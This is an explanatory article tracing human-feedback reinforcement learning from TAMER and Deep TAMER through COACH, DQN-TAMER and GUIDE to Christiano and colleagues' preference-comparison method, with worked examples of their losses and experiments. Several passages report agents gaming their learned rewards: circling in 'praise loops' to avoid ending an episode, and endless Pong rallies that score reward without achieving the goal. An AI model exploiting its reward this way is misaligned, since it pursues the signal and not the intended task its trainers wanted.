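# Deep TAMER and the human-feedback methods that led to RLHF

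## From TAMER to Deep TAMER: predicting a trainer's approval

Deep TAMER trains a computer agent using live feedback from a person, who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. A neural network learns to predict those signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed the method with Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), they reported that 15 minutes of feedback could produce an agent that played an Atari bowling game better than most of its trainers.

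Several groups were then looking for ways to replace a programmed score with human judgement. In one approach, people pick the better of two recorded behaviours. This became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Deep TAMER is also built around a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgement, but it learns from a different kind of judgement and uses the prediction differently.

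In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state, which in a bowling video game is roughly what is on the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving up or releasing the ball. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Normally a programmer supplies a reward, a number that arrives after each action, such as the count of pins knocked down. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Future rewards count as much as immediate ones when γ is 1, while an agent with γ at 0 is called myopic because only the immediate reward counts.

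Learning this way is slow. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in the agent, needed tens of millions of video frames to learn good strategies for Atari games, while a person watching usually knows from the start what good play looks like. People commonly pass that knowledge on to the agent in three ways. In demonstration, a person performs the task and the agent imitates them. In evaluative feedback, a trainer watches the agent live and sends a number, such as +1 or −1, to rate its recent behaviour. In pairwise comparison, a labeler picks the better of two recorded behaviours.

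### TAMER

Stone and a doctoral student, Brad Knox, had built the original TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on evaluative feedback. Knox and Stone (2008) argued in *TAMER* that judging a performance takes less skill and effort than giving one, so a trainer could teach a task they couldn't perform themselves.

TAMER replaces the programmed reward with feedback from a human trainer. It assumes that the trainer has an internal function H(s, a), which gives the trainer's opinion of taking action a in state s. The agent cannot observe this function directly, so it uses the trainer's key presses as labels for state-action pairs and fits an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), by supervised learning. It then takes the available action with the highest estimate. Ĥ need not match H exactly, as long as it ranks the actions in the same order. The agent does not learn from the absence of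 a key press, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that in practice the trainer keeps an agent from getting stuck, even if it always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Each criticism lowers the prediction for the action just taken, until another action has the highest prediction and the agent tries that instead. This fails only when there are good actions that the trainer does not know about.

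Timing is harder to handle because people take a moment to react, and in a fast game the agent has already taken several other actions by the time the trainer presses the key. Working out which earlier action the trainer meant is called credit assignment. Knox and Stone assumed a probability distribution over the trainer's delay, with no chance of a reaction faster than 0.2 seconds, and gave each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

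TAMER was tested on two games. In Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second, nine trainers brought their agents to an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A rival method cleared about 5 lines by then, although its designers had discarded a variant that reached about 42 and then got worse. Other algorithms had learned nothing by the third game, but after thousands of games the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to climb out, 19 trainers produced agents that on average outperformed a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five episodes and then performed about as well. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. TAMER learns very quickly at first but has a lower ceiling, so it suits tasks where each failed attempt has serious consequences.

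### Praise loops

In 2008 Knox and Stone argued that a trainer judges an action with its consequences in mind, so the trainer's signal already describes the action's long-term value. The agent therefore only has to maximize the next signal, whereas a standard algorithm would treat each key press as reward and maximize the expected total of future reward.

A second reason came later, when Knox and Stone's 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* described the "positive circuits" problem. People praise more than they scold. Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, including some whose Tetris agents could barely clear a line. Suppose such a person is teaching a robot to walk to a goal, and the session ends when it arrives. There is probably a circle the robot can walk that earns more praise than blame on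 each lap. If the robot adds up all future praise without discounting, its best option is to walk the circle forever, because reaching the goal would end the praise.

Slight discounting does not remove the difficulty. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted value of future praise is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A trainer whose keys give +1 and −1 would have to make the path to the goal worth more than 50 for the agent to prefer it.

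Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, checked whether this happens with real feedback. They took the 19 reward models learned from the Mountain Car trainers and ran a conventional algorithm on each at a range of discount factors (γ). The car failed to reach the hilltop within the 400 steps allowed with all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone examined five of the agents trained at γ = 1 and found all five repeating a loop. The trainers had given their feedback to myopic agents, however, and might have behaved differently with an agent that looked ahead. So in a second experiment, people recruited online trained agents in a small maze, each agent with its own discount factor from the start. Success again fell as γ rose, and 86.6% of the trainers gave feedback that contained at least one praise loop.

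Knox and Stone describe limits to the argument for myopia in the same article. When they changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and praise continued to count, agents with γ at 0.99 learned well. Those agents also learned where the goal was, which a myopic agent cannot do, and this helps when the usual route is blocked. A myopic agent learns only which action the trainer likes in each situation, so the trainer has to manage its behaviour step by step.

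### How Deep TAMER learns

Deep TAMER keeps TAMER's myopic rule but replaces its linear model with a deep network. The linear model was a weighted sum of features, which somebody had to design for each game. Warnell told Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, that TAMER "implicitly requires an expert programmer" to give the agent this knowledge in advance. In Atari Bowling, the state is the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in all. A deep network can find its own features in such images, but it usually needs far more data than a person can supply by pressing keys. Most of Deep TAMER's design is meant to address this shortage of data.

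Before any trainer gives feedback, an agent plays at random in a simulator and the experimenters save the screens. They use these screens to train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses each screen into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the screen from that list. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and reconstructed images. The encoder, which has 76,035 parameters, then stays fixed, so the agent doesn't have to learn how to process screens from the trainer's feedback.

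A small network on top of the encoder has two layers of 16 units each and one output for each of the game's four actions (do nothing, up, down, bowl). Each output is the predicted feedback Ĥ(s, a) for that action. Only this network learns during the live session. At every step the agent reads the screen, takes the action with the highest output, and records the state, the action and the step's start and end times. The agent doesn't use the game's score, which is why the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as replacing the task reward instead of adding to it.

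When the trainer sends a signal h, the algorithm compares it with the prediction for each recent step, using a weighted squared loss:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w is the probability that the trainer meant that step. Warnell and colleagues assume that the delay between a step and the trainer's signal is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so steps outside that range get no weight.

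One press of the "good" key gives h = +1. The game runs at about 20 steps a second, so each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The 3.8-second window therefore holds 3.8 / 0.05 = 76 steps, each with a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013. The press pulls the prediction for each of these steps slightly towards +1. (The paper also gives the window's lower bound as 0.28 seconds, which would reduce the window to about 74 steps.) Trainers sent a signal roughly every 25 steps, so the windows overlap and a typical step falls inside about three of them. If two of those signals were praise and one was criticism, the prediction for that step settles between the two.

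A flat window models human reaction time only crudely. Warnell and colleagues also compared it with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off. Knox and Stone had drawn a curve of this kind in 2009 that gave most of the credit to roughly the last second before the signal. A narrow window gives cleaner labels if the trainer is prompt, but misses the intended action if the trainer is slow.

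Each signal is valuable, so the algorithm uses it many times. It stores every signal, with all the steps in that signal's window, in a feedback replay buffer. It updates the network as soon as a new signal arrives, so that the trainer sees some effect on the agent's behaviour. Every 10 steps, it also updates the network on a random batch of old signals from the buffer. Over 100 steps, that comes to 10 updates from the buffer and about 4 from new signals.

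The loss differs from TAMER's in a way that is easy to miss. TAMER first adds up its predictions over the window, each multiplied by its share of the credit, and compares the total with the signal:

TAMER: (h − Σ wᵢĤᵢ)²

Deep TAMER: Σ wᵢ(Ĥᵢ − h)²

Suppose a window holds two steps with a weight of one half each, the signal is 1, and the network predicts 2 for one step and 0 for the other. TAMER compares the weighted total of the predictions, which is 1, with the signal, so its error is zero. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the signal separately, so both are off by 1 and it adjusts both. In general, when the weights add up to one, Deep TAMER's loss equals TAMER's plus the weighted variance of the predictions within the window. The variance term pushes the agent to treat every step in the window as equally good or bad. This is a cruder assumption about what the trainer meant, but it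 makes each pair of step and signal a separate training example that can go into random batches like any other data.

Neither loss accounts for the possibility that H itself changes during training. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and the COACH paper later made this its main criticism of TAMER.

### The Bowling study

Deep reinforcement learning had done badly at Atari Bowling, even though the game looks easy. The player moves a figure up or down to choose a line, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. After days of training, several algorithms scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, probably because the points arrive long after the actions that earned them.

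Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER. Each first played two games, which measured their own skill, and then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. The experimenters then reset the agent and recorded a 15-minute session, in which a trainer typically gave on the order of 1,000 signals. For comparison, other sessions used the original TAMER on the same screens, with five trainers in the first version of the paper and nine in the revised version of January 2018. The other baselines were Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms that learn from the game's score, and the method from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which starts from recorded human play.

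In Warnell and colleagues' experiment, the average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes of training. By the end of the 15 minutes, it had also passed the score of a professional game tester reported in earlier Atari research. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their own trainers. Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and neither did the original TAMER, whose linear model could learn little from raw pixels.

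Beating a trainer who has played two games is a modest achievement, so the professional tester is a better benchmark. Fifteen minutes is too little training for Double DQN or A3C, and it is more informative that such algorithms still failed at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps. The comparison with TAMER shows that Deep TAMER as a whole works on images where TAMER did not, but the encoder, loss and buffer all changed together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the result is impressive given the equipment. The session ran in real time on ordinary hardware without a simulator running in the background, which Warnell and colleagues name as a difference from the comparison-based method that Christiano and colleagues published the same year.

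Warnell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game and barely tuned the algorithm's settings. Bowling is also a favourable case for live feedback, because a trainer can see at once whether the figure is standing in the right place, while an algorithm that relies on the score gets no feedback until the pins fall.

Two later studies from Duke University tested the method with more people and on harder tasks. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) added a second network that outputs continuous movements, because the original method can only choose from a fixed list of actions. They had 50 people train agents on three games. Agents trained by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests beat conventional algorithms by about 10 points on a modified Bowling game after 5 minutes of training. These agents also learned faster in a maze with a hidden treasure, but did no better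 in a game of hide-and-seek against a moving opponent.

The second study, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), comes from largely the same group, and its authors include Waytowich, who helped design Deep TAMER. It again used 50 trainers, who gave continuous feedback by hovering a mouse over a scale. GUIDE converts this feedback into reward, adds it to the game's own reward and maximizes the discounted sum with γ at 0.99. This arrangement is prone to praise loops, although a penalty for every step and a 15-second limit on each maze episode probably limited them. On Bowling, all the methods performed about the same. On the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, GUIDE's success rate, averaged over all the trainers, was up to 40 percentage points higher than the extended Deep TAMER's. Part of that lead must come from the game's reward, which GUIDE received and Deep TAMER did not.

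## COACH, Deep COACH and DQN-TAMER: what a trainer's praise means

TAMER and Deep TAMER assume that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each state, so the same move should get the same signal at the start of a session and at the end. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argued that feedback is instead policy-dependent, meaning that people judge an action against how well the agent has been behaving. In their account, a trainer praises a mediocre move from a poor performer but not from a good one. They built a learning algorithm on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

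Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on. This could be because they stop praising what the agent already does well, or because they get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which some people would praise an action and others would criticize it.

### The virtual dog

The experimenters recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with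 labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

Each dog made three walks. On the first two it behaved as the participant had been led to expect, and on the third it always took the alright route. The first step of the third walk was therefore the same for every participant, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
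|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. A fixed function H(s, a) cannot give one step both a positive and a negative value, so the result counts against TAMER's assumption. The measurement is rough, though, because responses varied widely within every group, the paper does not report the number of participants, and the experimenters had drawn attention to the dog's ability before training began.

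### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning already uses, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it also follows its policy in s, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent picks each action there. The advantage is therefore positive if an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

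As a made-up example, suppose three actions in some state have Q values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves well everywhere else. If it nearly always picks the worst action, V is close to 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. If it nearly always picks the best action, V is close to 10 and the middle action has an advantage of about −5. The dog experiment showed the same pattern, with a mediocre step being an improvement for a badly behaved dog and a lapse for a well-behaved one.

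The advantage of a good action also shrinks as the agent takes it more often. When the agent picks all three actions equally often, V is 5 and the best action has an advantage of 5. When it picks the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, V is 9.25 and the advantage is only 0.75. At 100%, the advantage is zero. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage can therefore stop praising an action once the agent takes it reliably, without having to signal that training is over.

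The dog experiment only partly supports this model. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero on every step, yet participants gave the alright dog an average of −18.3 for repeating its route. They were probably comparing that route with the shortest one as well as with the dog's past behavior.

### COACH

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates values and, after each step, computes how much better or worse things went than expected, which on average equals the advantage. COACH drops the critic and puts the trainer's signal f in its place:

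Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, Δθ is the change to them, and α is the size of the learning step. π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

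COACH uses the trainer's feedback to change the agent's policy directly, without first learning a reward model to predict that feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore classes it as guidance that acts on the gradient, not as a replacement for the reward. When the trainer leaves, the agent keeps its policy but has nothing left to learn from.

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical result that its updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the trainer's feedback on average equals Q(s, a) minus some amount that is the same for every action in the state. The advantage satisfies this condition because it subtracts V(s), which doesn't depend on the action. This is demanding for a person, who would have to know both the long-term consequences of the action and the agent's current policy. MacGlashan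 and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer can only estimate the policy by watching the agent.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with a perfect trainer, whether the feedback is the immediate reward for an action, a plain right-or-wrong signal, or the advantage. When γ is below 1, later steps in an episode should count for less, but COACH gives the tenth step as much weight as the first. If the trainer's signals are immediate rewards, the algorithm then behaves as though γ were 1, the setting in which Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents got stuck in praise loops. Shah and colleagues multiplied each update by γ raised to the number of steps so far and proved that this variant converges for all three kinds of feedback.

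### Two minutes with a robot

COACH accounts for the trainer's reaction time by applying each signal to what the agent was doing six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. To spread credit further back, it uses an eligibility trace, a running total of the recent ∇π/π terms that shrinks by a factor λ at every step. The signal multiplies this total, so recent actions get most of the credit and older ones get progressively less.

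MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so the credit took nearly four minutes to halve, long enough to cover a whole training session.

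One of the co-authors taught the robot five behaviours around a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. In three, the robot followed the ball, kept its distance from it, or hid from it. For the other two, the trainer started with simpler behaviours. To make the robot go back and forth between the two objects, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with the cylinder, and then set out both. To make it drive to the cylinder, the trainer used what animal trainers call lure training, first teaching it to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressing +4 when it arrived.

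TAMER learned the three simple behaviours and failed at the two composite ones. It tended to forget earlier lessons, so after training with the cylinder the robot had lost some of what it knew about the ball and drifted off course. Its failure with the lure came more from the experimenters' settings than from the meaning of praise. They had set TAMER to credit only the actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before a signal, so one signal could not reward a whole journey. The trainer also knew both algorithms and used the strategies that COACH was designed for, and the paper describes the results without scoring them. The results show that COACH works on a real robot, but they are weak evidence about how much better it is than TAMER.

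MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which TAMER reliably unlearns a behaviour because the trainer praises it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay, using many rapid button presses that TAMER added up into one large signal, and then taught it to move. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

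Suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for "stay" and 3 for "move", so the robot stays. The trainer gives a mild +1. TAMER treats this as a measurement of how good staying is and lowers its prediction. If the update closes 60% of the gap, the prediction for "stay" falls to 5 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6, which is below 3, so the robot now moves. COACH doesn't predict feedback. It multiplies an update that makes staying more likely by +1, so the same praise makes the robot more likely to stay.

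This failure occurs only when signals differ in size. If every press counts separately as +1 or −1, as in the Deep TAMER example in the previous section, the prediction for a praised action settles at or below 1, and further praise does not lower it. Deep TAMER can still go wrong when the trainer's standards change. If an action earns praise early and criticism later, both labels remain in the replay buffer, and the network learns to predict a value between them.

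### Deep COACH

The original COACH used a linear policy on hand-made image features. Deep TAMER had removed the same limitation from TAMER, and Arumugam, Lee and colleagues removed it from COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019). Like Warnell's group, they used a fixed, pretrained encoder and used the feedback to train only a small network on top.

Deep COACH also added a replay buffer, which is harder to reconcile with COACH than with TAMER. Each entry is a window of up to 10 steps that ends with a signal from the trainer. Since the policy has changed by the time the agent reuses a window, the algorithm multiplies each step by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. The ratio corrects for the change in the agent's behaviour but not for the change in the trainer's opinion. If feedback depends on the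 policy, as COACH assumes, replaying old praise for a mediocre action strengthens an action that the trainer might now criticize.

Another addition, entropy regularization, rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities nearly equal. The agent always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are close, a few feedback signals can change what it does, and the trainer sees a response. Without this, the linear COACH agent sometimes got stuck repeating one action, however much the trainer criticized it.

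Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a 10-by-10 room in the game Minecraft, where the agent saw only the screen and could go forward, turn left or turn right. In one task it had to reach a gold block in the middle, and in the other it had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Patrolling is awkward to express as a conventional reward because an agent that earned points at the corners would stay in one corner and collect them. The agent learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. The trainers gave mostly criticism in the block task, unlike Knox and Stone's trainers. They also gave less feedback as the agent improved, as the advantage model predicts.

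Deep TAMER learned to reach the block about as reliably as Deep COACH, but it needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On patrol, it went round the room but stopped often. It sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses after updates from its buffer, but it almost always corrected itself.

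This comparison provides limited evidence because two of the authors were the only trainers, each algorithm had just five runs on the block task and three on patrol, and the experimenters slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. The left-right loops may also come from the credit settings rather than from misreading praise. A step lasted about a second, and Deep TAMER spread each feedback signal evenly over the period from 0.2 to 2 seconds before it, so criticism of a left turn could fall equally on the adjacent right turn. Deep COACH gave each earlier step only 35% of the credit of the step after it.

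Warnell and colleagues report that Deep TAMER's trainers gave roughly 1,000 feedback signals a session, though Arumugam and colleagues object that the paper gave no totals, which left the method's efficiency unclear. The figure is at least ten times what Deep COACH needed, but the totals can't be compared directly because Deep TAMER's Bowling agent made about 20 decisions a second and Deep COACH's Minecraft agent made about one. Arumugam and colleagues called for a proper study with inexperienced trainers.

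### DQN-TAMER

A trainer may also give signals irregularly or walk away before the agent has finished learning. An agent that depends entirely on feedback is then in trouble, whatever the feedback means. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, addressed this by letting the agent learn from the task's own reward at the same time. Their agent keeps two functions. One is Deep TAMER's estimate of the trainer's feedback, Ĥ(s, a). The other, Q̂(s, a), estimates the return in the ordinary sense, and the agent learns it with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

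α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. The human weight α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps and eventually approaches zero. The trainer therefore steers the early exploration, while the task's reward determines the final policy. The method is plain DQN when α_h is zero and Deep TAMER when α_q is zero.

Arakawa and colleagues replaced human trainers with programs in their main experiments, which let them control each flaw in the feedback separately. In Maze, the agent had to find a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, and in Taxi it had to collect a passenger and drop them at one of four places. The program gave +1 when the agent got closer to its target and −1 otherwise. Signals came up to two steps late, some never came, and in some experiments the program stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. The agent didn't know the true distribution of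 delays and assumed that zero, one and two steps were equally likely. Every result is an average over 30 runs.

Adding the feedback to the task's reward helped DQN when the feedback was prompt, but when it was delayed, this did no better than DQN alone. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving when the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER was the most robust to all of these conditions and outperformed the other methods on both tasks after the feedback stopped. Unlike Deep TAMER, it also learned from the task's reward, so the comparison is a fair test of combining the two sources but not of how well Deep TAMER learns from a trainer's feedback.

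In their review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) doubt that the simulated signals represent real ones. People praise too much, change their standards and judge an agent by its past. The program scores a move only by distance to the goal, so it always gives the same move the same feedback. TAMER assumes this kind of trainer, and the dog experiment is evidence against that assumption. The feedback is also a poor guide in a maze, because the program counts distance in rows and columns and ignores walls, so it penalizes any detour the agent has to make.

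A person did train the agent in one demonstration, when a small robot car learned to navigate a physical maze. A camera filmed the person's face, and software converted a happy expression to +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness to −1. The car learned the route even though the software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues recorded this on video but reported no scores.

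### GUIDE

GUIDE, the Duke University method that 50 people tried, adds feedback to the task's reward. This arrangement failed in Arakawa's simulations when feedback was delayed. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the delay by shifting all feedback earlier by a fixed amount, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They could do this because the ratings were continuous, so they didn't have to guess which actions a single key press referred to.

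Their version of Deep TAMER for continuous movements used one network to predict the feedback and another to find the movement with the highest prediction. Since GUIDE's lead over this version partly reflects the game's reward, a better measure of what the trainers contributed is the comparison with DDPG, the conventional algorithm inside GUIDE, which received the game's reward and no feedback. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate on the two harder games was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's, and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached DDPG's level in half the training time. (The paper puts the correlation between trainers' test rankings and their agents' performance at 7.522, which must be a mistake, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.)

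After 10 minutes the trainer left, and a network trained to predict the ratings supplied them for another 10. This network is a reward model in a fuller sense than Deep TAMER's, because it provides rewards to a separate learning algorithm without the trainer present. But the method assumes, as TAMER does, that the same behaviour always deserves the same rating. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare it with COACH or Deep COACH.

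In the more recent *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer picks from a few simple cues that indicate how the agent should change its action. A cue gives the agent more information than a verdict of good or bad. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the ratings from the GUIDE study and found that people had given very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times in a session.

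## Learning from pairs of clips: Christiano et al. and the contrast with scalar feedback

A trainer who rates an agent has to keep one scale in mind for a whole session. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead showed people two short recordings of an agent and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, and a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm learned from the model's predictions, so the agent could practise for millions of steps on a few hours of human judgement. The paper came out in June, shortly before Deep TAMER.

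### Three processes

The method runs three processes asynchronously, so the agent keeps training while the labelers work. In the first, the agent acts and the learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize the discounted sum of predicted rewards. The second cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the agent's behaviour and sends them in pairs to a labeler, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

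A labeler judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. The score of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards r̂ over its steps:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

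If the clips score 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the labeler prefers clip 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If both clips last 25 steps and every step earns an extra point, the scores become 27 and 26 and the probability is still 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, so the method shifts the predicted rewards to average zero.

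An arbitrary zero point would matter in a task that can end early. If every step brings a positive reward, the agent gains by delaying the end, which is why Knox and Stone's agents went in circles to collect more praise. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal information about the goal that the labelers didn't supply. Removing them also meant that adding a constant to every reward no longer changed which policy was best.

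Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the labeler picks clip 2. Each update raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers them in the other, and the changes are larger when the model gave that choice a low probability. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the method discards "can't tell" answers.

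People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The method therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or 71%. This assumption has more effect when the clips' scores are far apart. If they differ by 10 points, a wrong answer would add a loss of 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 with the assumption, so one mistake cannot distort the model much.

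The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The method averages their normalized predictions. To choose which pairs to send the labeler, it draws ten times as many as it needs and selects those on which the networks disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

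### Robots, Atari and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips. In parallel runs, an oracle program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward.

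On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent that learned from the true reward. People's answers ranged from half as useful as the oracle's to equally useful. The exception was Ant, a walking robot task, where people's answers were clearly better, apparently because people had been instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons from people. With 3,300 comparisons from the oracle, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider, but it never caught up in Breakout and Space Invaders. With human labelers, it failed to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, however, the agent learned better from people than from the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes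 another car and so rarely scores, whereas the labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The method also taught behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and each benchmark result with human labellers comes from a single run, so the experiments show that the method can work but give weaker evidence of how reliably it does.

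Labelers have to keep comparing clips as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent learned to get high predicted reward without achieving the rest. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

### Earlier work on preferences

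Christiano and colleagues say their basic approach is the same as that of Riad Akrour and co-workers in France. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, designed their method with robot swarms in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The agent demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether it beats the best demonstration so far, and the algorithm fits a weighted sum of features to these rankings. The method learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings in Mountain Car and in a cancer-treatment problem. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of human error that assumes people misjudge only pairs that are close in value. The 10% allowance in Christiano and colleagues' model instead assumes that some errors have nothing to do with how close the pair is.

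The practice of comparing short clips comes from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The two clips in each pair started from the same state, and an expert, played by a program in their experiments, chose the one closer to a target policy. Christiano and colleagues dropped the common starting point, replaced hand-made features with deep networks and used real people. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

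TAMER has a smaller part in this account. Christiano and colleagues cite it as work that also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings where an agent can learn the desired policy quickly, and they describe its algorithm as less similar to theirs. Arumugam and colleagues, who developed Deep COACH, nevertheless called the comparison method "TAMER-inspired". Both TAMER and the comparison method do fit a model to human judgement and let the agent learn from that model. But Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and Wilson as their direct sources, and the 2014 paper by Akrour's group already treated TAMER as a parallel answer to the difficulty of writing numerical rewards. Deep TAMER cannot be a source for the comparison method, because the Deep TAMER paper cites the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

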